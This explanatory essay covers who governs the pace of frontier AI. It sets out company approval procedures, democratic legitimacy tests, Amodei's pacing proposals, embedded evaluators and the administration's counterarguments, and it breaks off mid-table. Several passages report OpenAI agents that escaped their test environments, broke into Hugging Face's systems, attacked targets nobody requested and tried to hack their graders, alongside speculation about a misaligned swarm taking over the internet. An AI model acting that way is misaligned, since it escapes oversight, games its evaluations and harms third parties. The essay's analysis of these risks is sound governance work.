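# Who Decides How Fast Frontier AI Is Developed, and Whether the Decision Is Democratic

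## What is being decided, and what would make the decision democratic

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time a company builds it. Few companies can afford to build one. In late 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini; Meta; and the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Chinese companies compete with all of them. Together, these companies' decisions about how much to spend, how long to test and when to release models set the pace of frontier AI, meaning how fast the most capable models improve and how soon they come into use.

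In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly wrote that the industry must slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) assumes the leaders are sincere and asks who, inside or outside these companies, has the authority to stop anything.

### From computing budget to release

To build a model, a company first buys or rents computing power in data centres full of specialised chips, often years before it knows exactly what it will train there. During the training run, the model processes vast amounts of text and other data, and its billions of internal numbers, called weights, are adjusted until it predicts that data well. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the company gives the model tasks, grades its attempts and strengthens whatever worked. Staff test the model along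 the way for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, when the model runs in sealed-off environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for real work; and external deployment, when customers get it.

Nobody at any of these companies signs a paper that sets "the pace". It is the sum of at least six decisions:

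- how much computing power to buy;
- when to start a training run, or continue one;
- how far AI may do the research itself;
- how long to test;
- when to let employees use the model;
- when to release it.

Each developer writes its own rules on who signs off. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, is its published policy on the tests and safeguards a model needs. Under it, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. This version dates from April 2025 and is already becoming outdated. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considers the original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

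Decisions about computing power come first and bind the company longest. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Executives sign and boards approve commercial contracts of this kind. The conditions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depend on what a model can do, so buying chips triggers none of them. But a company that has promised to pay for chips has a strong reason to use them.

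Starting training is also the company's own choice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in August 2026 the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and put its largest planned run on hold. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. It is less clear who would accept or refuse the documentation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, provides that a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but that sentence does not name an approver. For detail on deployment decisions, the document refers back to the Preparedness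 Framework.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model is "High" when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024. It is "Critical" when it can fully automate the research. One sign of that would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The framework requires only tighter security at High, but at Critical OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The thresholds are far apart, and between them AI can take over more and more of the research without any rule requiring a new decision.

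The Frontier Governance Framework requires evaluations before deployment but sets no minimum period for them, so whoever sets the release date in effect also sets the time for testing. An incident in 2026 suggests why this matters. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. One case can't establish how long checking generally takes, but this one shows that two months can pass before even people with full access understand a warning sign.

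Internal deployment attracts less notice than release, but perhaps it deserves as much. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) lists what a model can reach once OpenAI's employees start using it at work: the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure. OpenAI treats this as a large change in risk and requires a safety review first. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and the board committee oversees it. Models can do a great deal even before this, at the research stage, where OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

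Release has the clearest approval process. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk and advises leadership on whether to deploy. The board committee can then hold back the release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court to "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". So the committee's power is real, although the group calls the evidence limited.

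Checks on a model's release only weakly limit the pace of development. Rosenbacke and colleagues call release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and by then the company has paid for the chips, trained the model and, in many cases, started using it internally.

### Four tests of a democratic decision

Suppose a company wants to build a gas-fired power station at the edge of a town, and it owns the land and has the money. In most democracies that isn't enough to let it build, and the reasons can be grouped into four tests.

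Authorisation concerns who gave the decision-maker its power. The company needs permission from a council or a minister whom voters chose, or from an agency that acts under a law their representatives passed. *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, by the political scientists Erman and Furendal, applies the same standard to AI. It counts as "democratic agents" only those whom the people have authorised, either directly, as when citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirectly, as when elected governments appoint the European Commission. Technology companies have neither kind of mandate. Erman and Furendal give them credit when they are open, consult widely and respect human rights, but such conduct does not give them democratic authority.

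Inclusion concerns whose interests are heard and on which questions. Residents who would live beside the chimney should get a hearing, and so should households that want cheaper electricity. Letting the town comment on the colour of the cladding is not enough if it has no say in whether to build. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, find that corporate consultations on AI are similarly limited. They often cover a user interface or a single policy, but seldom the early choices about what to build. Cohen and Suzor also identify a difficulty that the town does not have, which is that the public affected by a general-purpose model keeps changing as new uses appear.

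Contestability is about who can challenge the decision. Objectors to the power station can appeal or go to court. Cohen and Suzor name three conditions that make such a challenge more than symbolic: people must be able to organise, power must be divided so that whoever makes the decision does not also judge the complaint, and challengers need information from independent sources. For the town, this means a residents' association, a judge who does not work for the operator, and an environmental study that the operator did not write alone.

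Accountability concerns who can punish or remove the decider. Voters can throw out the council, and a regulator can fine the operator or withdraw its licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish accountability from answerability, the duty to explain. A company that publishes its reasons for releasing a model has explained itself, but it is accountable only if someone can impose a consequence when those reasons are bad.

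A decision can pass some of these tests and fail others. A minister who approves the station without a hearing has authority and can lose office, but has left people out of the decision. A decision can also pass all four tests and still be a mistake, since none of them measures whether the station is safe or the electricity is cheap.

Most business decisions would fail these tests, and few people mind. A bakery doesn't need a public mandate to open on Sundays. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the case for making a decision democratically is stronger when it harms or benefits third parties, when those people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the process. The power station meets these conditions. The paper's AI examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release, and choices that significantly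 speed up or redirect society's course. If its argument is right, the pace of frontier AI is closer to the power station than to the bakery. Someone who thinks AI's effects will be modest, or that customers can simply decline to use it, has reason to disagree.

### Three meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies often claim to be democratising AI already, but they usually mean something other than democratic governance. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four uses of the phrase: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of the profits, and democratic governance. Leaving profits aside, the other three matter for the question of pace.

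The most common meaning of "democratizing AI" is widening access. More people can use the tools because they are cheaper or take less skill, and some people get the weights to modify for themselves. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, a 2024 study of how machine-learning papers use the word, found that the main stated goals were access and use, and that 75% of the papers stated no goal. Access can conflict with public control because, as Seger and colleagues point out, the public might prefer to restrict some systems, and a democratic decision would then reduce access.

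Another meaning is public input into how a model behaves, including what it refuses, how it handles politics and which values it follows. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on such rules. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic trained a research model on the results and used one of the clauses in a model it deployed. The project did not ask participants whether or when Anthropic should build the model.

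The third meaning is public control over whether and when developers build and release a model, and it is the only one that covers the pace of development. The companies have begun to use "democratic" in this sense too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment, and for "pacing the frontier" through both government intervention and collective action among developers. How much control the public would have, relative to developers, depends on details that OpenAI had not yet published.

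### A scale from consultation to binding decision

Ovadya and colleagues built their Democracy Levels framework to measure that share. It tracks how much power has passed from a "unilateral authority", such as a company, to a democratic process, such as an election or a citizens' assembly (a body of people chosen by lot). Their running example is a set of rules on how far AI may persuade people. Applied to a release date, the scale looks like this:

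| Level | Who has the power | Example: releasing a model |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company decides alone | Executives set the date |
| L1 | The public informs the decision | The company consults an assembly, then does as it sees fit |
| L2 | The public specifies the decision | The assembly writes release conditions, which apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
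| L3 | The public's decision binds | The company cannot veto the conditions |
| L4 | Binding processes start automatically | An assembly meets whenever a model crosses a set threshold |
| L5 | The public also governs the process | Democratic bodies decide when assemblies meet and how they work |

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues say Collective Constitutional AI is arguably at L1, because Anthropic chose the question and interpreted the answers. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 when it rules on individual posts, because those rulings bind the company, but only at L1 when it advises on policy.

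The Oversight Board also shows the limits of the scale. The Board's designers never meant it to represent the public, so a high level here shows only that Meta gave power away, and little about who received it. Ovadya and colleagues therefore add separate checks on quality, including whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the company can legally bind itself, and whether the public accepts the process. They warn that a poor process can be worse when its decisions are binding than when they are advisory.

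By this measure, OpenAI's internal procedure for training and release is at L0. Its board committee can say no to management, but the committee's members are neither elected by the public nor chosen by lot. Legislatures have begun to apply outside pressure. The Frontier Governance Framework exists because California and the European Union require developers to document how they handle severe risks.

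### Where the views part

Some people want the developers to set the pace, with outsiders checking their work. Others think elected leaders and the market have already chosen fast development. A third group thinks the public should decide, by law or through citizens' assemblies. These groups differ over values, but much of their dispute depends on four questions that evidence can help answer.

Who holds control? If a few founders or trustees can outvote everyone else, then trusting "the company" means trusting them.

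Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the AI race as a trap in which a developer that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. If that is accurate, even a well-meaning company has less choice than the statements it has signed suggest.

OpenAI paused for two weeks in August and, 日本時事新聞 also reports, again from 20 September to 1 October. These pauses show that a developer can stop for days, but not whether one could stop for months while its rivals carried on.

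Critics expect public control to be slow and to give an advantage to less democratic countries. Ovadya and colleagues reply that slowness is not inevitable if governments and companies invest in better processes. For AI this is only a hope, so evidence on whether public control works has to come from older technologies that the public has tried to govern.

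## The view that developers should set the pace, with outside checks

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI argue that the people who build frontier models should decide how to build them, that outsiders should check the work, and that governments should hold every developer to the same checks. This position is narrower than a right to set the pace of AI alone, which neither company claims. Amodei has defended the position at the greatest length, in a June 2026 essay and two more that autumn.

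### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI models have become better at building their successors. He fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the results. In September readers had to take most of this on trust, but in November METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published more evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and it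 guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Amodei also worries about the break-in at Hugging Face. He describes OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading them. The damage was small, but he thinks that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned (pursuing aims its developer never intended), could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible cost at hundreds of billions of dollars. He hasn't calculated this risk, and a sceptic can most easily reject the timing. The incident is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic and others have had milder ones of the same kind.

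Amodei now sees a use for slowing down, though he saw little in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. Nobody could say then what to do with the extra time, because the models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception. Studying them to learn about alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. It would also give the public more time to deliberate.

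So capability gains must slow, but they need not stop. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits, and he thinks AI can be built safely. If Anthropic came to believe it could not be, he adds, "we would stop", though Anthropic would judge for itself when that point had come.

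### Three steps, and the one Anthropic took alone

The September essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains models as well as the finished product.
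2. Democratic coordination: developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support.
3. Global coordination: the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

"Democratic" in the second step describes the countries where the companies are, and the September wording gives companies the main role. In November, Amodei described the same step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace.

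Embedded evaluators were the only measure Anthropic adopted on its own, and it asked governments to require them of its rivals. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. Its risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", according to a line from the September essay that *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singles out.

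The November essay calls for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. A 14-day version of the speed limit is already in use at Anthropic, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026).

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a company that fears AI should build it to start a "race to the top", in which one developer shows that a safety practice is possible and competition pushes others to copy it. Rivals can adopt safety techniques once the developer publishes them, and they lose recruits if they don't keep up. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people.

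Amodei concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because Anthropic's example draws other companies into the race towards more powerful AI as well as the race towards better safety. He considers even the best current safety practice woefully inadequate. Amodei's recruiting story also doesn't show which practices spread. A rival may copy a publication policy that is easy to adopt but refuse to copy a three-month delay.

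Embedded evaluators are a small test of the idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly pledged the same employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but finds the terms weaker than Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive. So Anthropic's example influenced its main rival, but OpenAI adopted a weaker practice than it had promised.

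### What developers know that governments don't

The argument from expertise is that only developers can see what a model does in time to act on it. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that a technology's effects can be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Congress can take several years to act. He also draws on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. When the company fixed a list of requirements in advance, he says, the likely result was that trivial ones took up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. The same flaw would be harder to correct in a statute than in a company policy.

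The claim that someone has to watch from inside the developer has good support. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, has a commercial interest in embedded evaluation, but its point about timing still holds.

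But developers can miss things too. OpenAI's own engineers took two months to understand the warning signs in the Hugging Face case. And if a METR team can learn enough in eleven weeks to estimate how fast Anthropic is moving, much of what outsiders lack is access, which the company controls. Outsiders also have different incentives. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, writes that outside scientists would suffer from a loss of control over AI but stand to gain much less than company employees from going faster. They would probably set standards that balance speed and safety differently. Developers' knowledge is a strong reason to give them a large part in the decision, but a much weaker reason to let them make it alone.

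### Who could stop a release

In his June essay, Amodei accepts much of this. He supported transparency laws while the risks were still vague, but now wants regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only on the basis of those four dangers, to guard against political favouritism.

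OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint from the same month, uses more democratic language but asks for a weaker check. It says decisions on pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" but should go through democratic processes. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

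CAISI could only advise, so the decision on a release date would sit near L1 on the scale from L0 to L5. OpenAI could reply that CAISI's job is to inform elected policymakers, who would decide on pace, and the blueprint leaves room for CAISI to take on new responsibilities. It also proposes enforceable penalties for companies that break reporting and safety rules. But a legislature that needs years to pass a law can't use an evaluation to stop a model due out next month.

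### Karpf's objection, and what evaluators have managed so far

Dave Karpf, who has spent years studying technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei is sincere but still doesn't want him to set the pace. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. Evaluators without legal force depend on the company's goodwill, and if they earn far less than the employees they work beside, they will eventually apply for jobs there.

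METR's first months inside Anthropic support both sides. Its staff found things that the company's public documents had not made clear. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would have had little reason to publish.

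However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check the reasoning. For an earlier review, which relied only on the company's internal risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change.

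OpenAI's terms are tighter in places. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell the public when OpenAI refuses. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by 4 December Apollo was already complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so far that Apollo will be unable to reach a firm finding.

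### Is METR independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands; the embedded work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR also accepts free model use from AI companies, worth millions of dollars by Gyges's estimate. Gyges argues that some of METR's funding traces back to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. One example is $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient financed. Gyges suspects Coefficient meant the money for METR, but admits there is no proof.

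METR says it relies on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. It acknowledges the free tokens, and says it discloses any conflicts of interest it can't remove. METR also has more money than before. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which could pay for a larger staff.

The most telling evidence comes from METR's own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier pilot with several companies. METR explains there that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that this made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. These concessions are modest, and few auditors would volunteer them, but they show how the need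 for future access can influence a report without anyone giving an order. A legal right of entry would remove that pressure, but more donations won't, because Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

### Self-interest, and the request for binding law

Karpf also objects that the proposals favour the leading company. Anthropic wants governments to require testing and auditing that it already does, which would cost its rivals more than it costs Anthropic. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, likewise allows that the call for pacing may be sincere, but notes that extra time would be strategically useful to the leading laboratories.

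Parts of the programme fit this explanation badly. A power to block dangerous models would probably affect the developers of the most capable models first. In the passages of the November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that federal law should mostly set minimum standards that states can add to, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm. OpenAI's blueprint would instead have federal law override state laws on the same frontier risks, which is what a company that only wanted comfortable rules would have asked for.

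The stock market listing is harder to defend. Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public", and Anthropic filed for its listing in October, six weeks after the essay. A defender could say that Anthropic has to stay near the front to lead a race to the top, and that this takes enormous sums of money. That may be true, but the same reasoning could be used to excuse almost any commercial decision by the company.

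The developers' best reply to the charge that voluntary checks depend on goodwill is that they are asking for binding law themselves. Amodei says Anthropic will put substantial money behind its proposal for mandatory testing. Karpf answers that an industry shouldn't draw up its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions, and he cites the former regulator Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could already enforce existing rules more aggressively. Anthropic also remains as free as before until a legislature acts. Even if Congress adopted the June proposal in full, the power to block would apply to deployment, and the company would keep control over buying chips and starting training runs. The speed limit in the November essay would also cover the research that companies do before they have anything to release.

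## The view that elected leaders and the market have already chosen speed

President Donald Trump answered Amodei's September essay within days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters during a trip to Ireland, and he called the companies' warnings a hoax. David Sacks and Jensen Huang took his side. Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that much of the industry depends on. Together their statements amount to a case that voters and customers have already chosen speed, and that the developers asking for limits have motives of their own.

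### The president's mandate

In a representative democracy, voters elect leaders to choose policies until the next election. Trump won, and he has been consistent about AI. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes his record. In January 2025 he revoked President Biden's directive on AI oversight, as the 2024 Republican platform had promised. Six months later his administration published a plan to speed up innovation and reduce federal scrutiny. In June 2026 he signed an order that lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models.

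The government has also shown that it can stop a model. That same month it banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. Since the administration has this power, it is making a choice when it leaves models alone, as it usually does. Trump's claim to set the pace is much stronger than Amodei's on the test of authorisation.

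But a general election covers many policies at once. Americans who voted in 2024 were also choosing a position on prices, immigration and much else, so the result can't show what they wanted on AI. They also couldn't have known about the Hugging Face break-in or the recent acceleration in AI research. 龙 reports in *黄仁勋发声* that Huang praised Trump's courage in holding his position while polls showed that a majority opposed it, which undercuts the idea that the public chose speed. A president is entitled to defy the polls, but his authority then comes from his office, and he can't also claim that the public wants what he is doing.

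The pace Trump has chosen is also unclear. By making government review optional, he left most of the decision with the companies, and some of them then asked to slow down. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI build most of the frontier models that the United States is using to compete with China. If the government has left the pace to them, deciding to go slower is as legitimate as deciding to go faster. Sacks accepts this for a company acting alone. He told the developers that if their unreleased models scared them, he supported their "decision to be responsible".

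The mandate is weaker on contestability. According to *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Boak, 2026), Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the White House had to use export controls for its June ban. Without a legal safety standard for frontier models, someone who thinks the president has allowed a dangerous one has little basis for challenging the decision in court. Voters can punish his party, but they cannot vote him out, because the Constitution bars him from another term.

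### A slowdown among rivals as a cartel

If the biggest carmakers agreed to improve their cars more slowly, few people would believe they were doing it for the public's good. Rivals who limit competition usually benefit at their customers' expense, and neither the customers nor the start-up that hoped to overtake them has a say in the agreement. Amodei wants AI developers to coordinate on safety and has asked Washington for the antitrust exception they would need. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks replies that the developers should stop pretending the law must be relaxed "so you can form a cartel". Since these companies are the frontier, he says, they could simply "agree not to build" superintelligence. This is an odd suggestion, because it too would be an agreement among the leading companies, which he had just objected to.

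Sacks also suspects regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or the agency meant to restrain it. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier. The columnist, Erick Erickson, says Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the piece. As Karpf objected, mandatory audits would also cost Anthropic less than its rivals, whereas liability grows with what a product does. People outside Trump's circle share the suspicion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", although they also propose a way to structure safety talks.

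This view is partly right, since a private pact on pace would have no public authority and could protect the companies that signed it. But nobody voted for the current pace either, and it results from separate decisions by the same few companies. A legislature could supply the missing authority by authorising a pact. It could write the limits into law, put an official in charge of the talks, and forbid any discussion of prices or customers. Those terms would be better evidence than the signatories' motives of whether the agreement protected outsiders or only profits.

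Sacks rejects a government approval process too. That leaves each company to slow down by itself, which is hard if it expects the others to carry on. The cartel argument is a strong objection to letting rivals set the pace in private, but a much weaker one to having a legislature set it. It also gives no reason to think the current speed is right.

### Customers and the cost of delay

Sacks and Huang trust buyers and existing law more than new regulators. Their view is close to permissionless innovation, the principle that anyone may build and sell something new without asking first, while the law deals with harm as it appears. Supporters of this principle assume that people are good judges of what is useful to them and that courts can make producers pay for damage. They add that regulators are biased towards caution, because the people harmed by a bad product are easier to see than those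 a delayed product would have helped.

Customers are spending heavily on AI. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August. Buyers can also choose open models. Fireworks, a company that runs these models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's programming interface had handled at the end of March.

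Delay also does harm. In *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026), Trump refuses to "stifle growth" of something he expects to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Huang says self-driving cars already have a tenth of the accident rate of human drivers. If he is right, each year's delay in putting them on the road leads to avoidable deaths, as does each year's delay in finding a medicine. A country whose growth is delayed by a year is also poorer in each year that follows.

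Suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for fifty years, and a catastrophe would wipe out all of them. Delaying AI by a year would give up a fiftieth of the total, so the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. The threshold would be lower if the catastrophe would also destroy things people already have. These figures are only an illustration, but they help explain why Huang and Amodei differ on delay. They disagree mostly about the danger, and much less about what would be lost by waiting. Huang gives a "0% chance" that the world will end by 2030, and if there is no danger to reduce, any delay is a waste. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce a serious risk.

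Huang supports his optimism with a list of failed predictions, such as the forecast that AI would replace radiologists within five years. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, including Amodei's for a takeover of the internet, but they don't justify a probability of exactly zero. They also weaken the case against delay, because if AI changes the economy more slowly than people expected, waiting a year means giving up less of the benefit.

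His best examples of AI's benefits come from specialised systems. He says he needs a self-driving car to drive, not to make him an omelette. A limit on the most capable general models would not have to delay self-driving cars or protein design.

Huang does accept a limit, saying development should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that only weeks earlier he had said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Several of their leaders have since said something close to that. Huang believes that ordinary engineering is enough, and that a company can let AI improve itself internally if it tests the product before release. But as Apollo Research pointed out, testing just before release would have come too late to catch the Hugging Face break-in. Huang also has a large commercial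 interest in speed. Nobody elected Nvidia, but PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* quotes him as saying of a slowdown that the company is "not going to let that happen".

A bigger gap in the market argument is that the people who bear the risk may not be customers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Firefox's more than 200 million users would be exposed to such an attack whether or not they had ever paid for AI. In October, a wave of critical software flaws strained the people who respond to attacks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber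 risks?*, treats that wave as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise.

Sacks would answer that product liability protects such people. It does help, and Europe is extending it. From 9 December, strict liability will cover standalone software, so victims won't have to prove that the maker was careless. But a court acts after the damage, and it needs a defendant it can identify and who can pay. Few companies could pay for the damage in Amodei's worst case. Governments can use both liability and earlier checks, as Europe will when it applies strict liability alongside its documentation rules for frontier developers.

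Sales figures can't show that customers chose the pace of AI development. A business that subscribes to Claude shows that it finds the current model worth the price. It has no way to choose slower development of the next model, and it may have to upgrade if its competitors do.

### The American lead over China

Asked about China, Huang said the United States should go as fast as it can "irrespective of anybody else", according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Trump's argument depends much more on the rivalry with China. It assumes that leading in AI matters enormously, that the United States would lose the lead if it slowed down, and that China would not slow down too.

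The size of the lead is at least partly measurable. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, and the best closed models are American, so comparing open and closed models gives a rough idea of the national gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on an index of general ability and measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) makes a similar comparison for cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

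| Ability | Open model | Lag behind closed models | Source |
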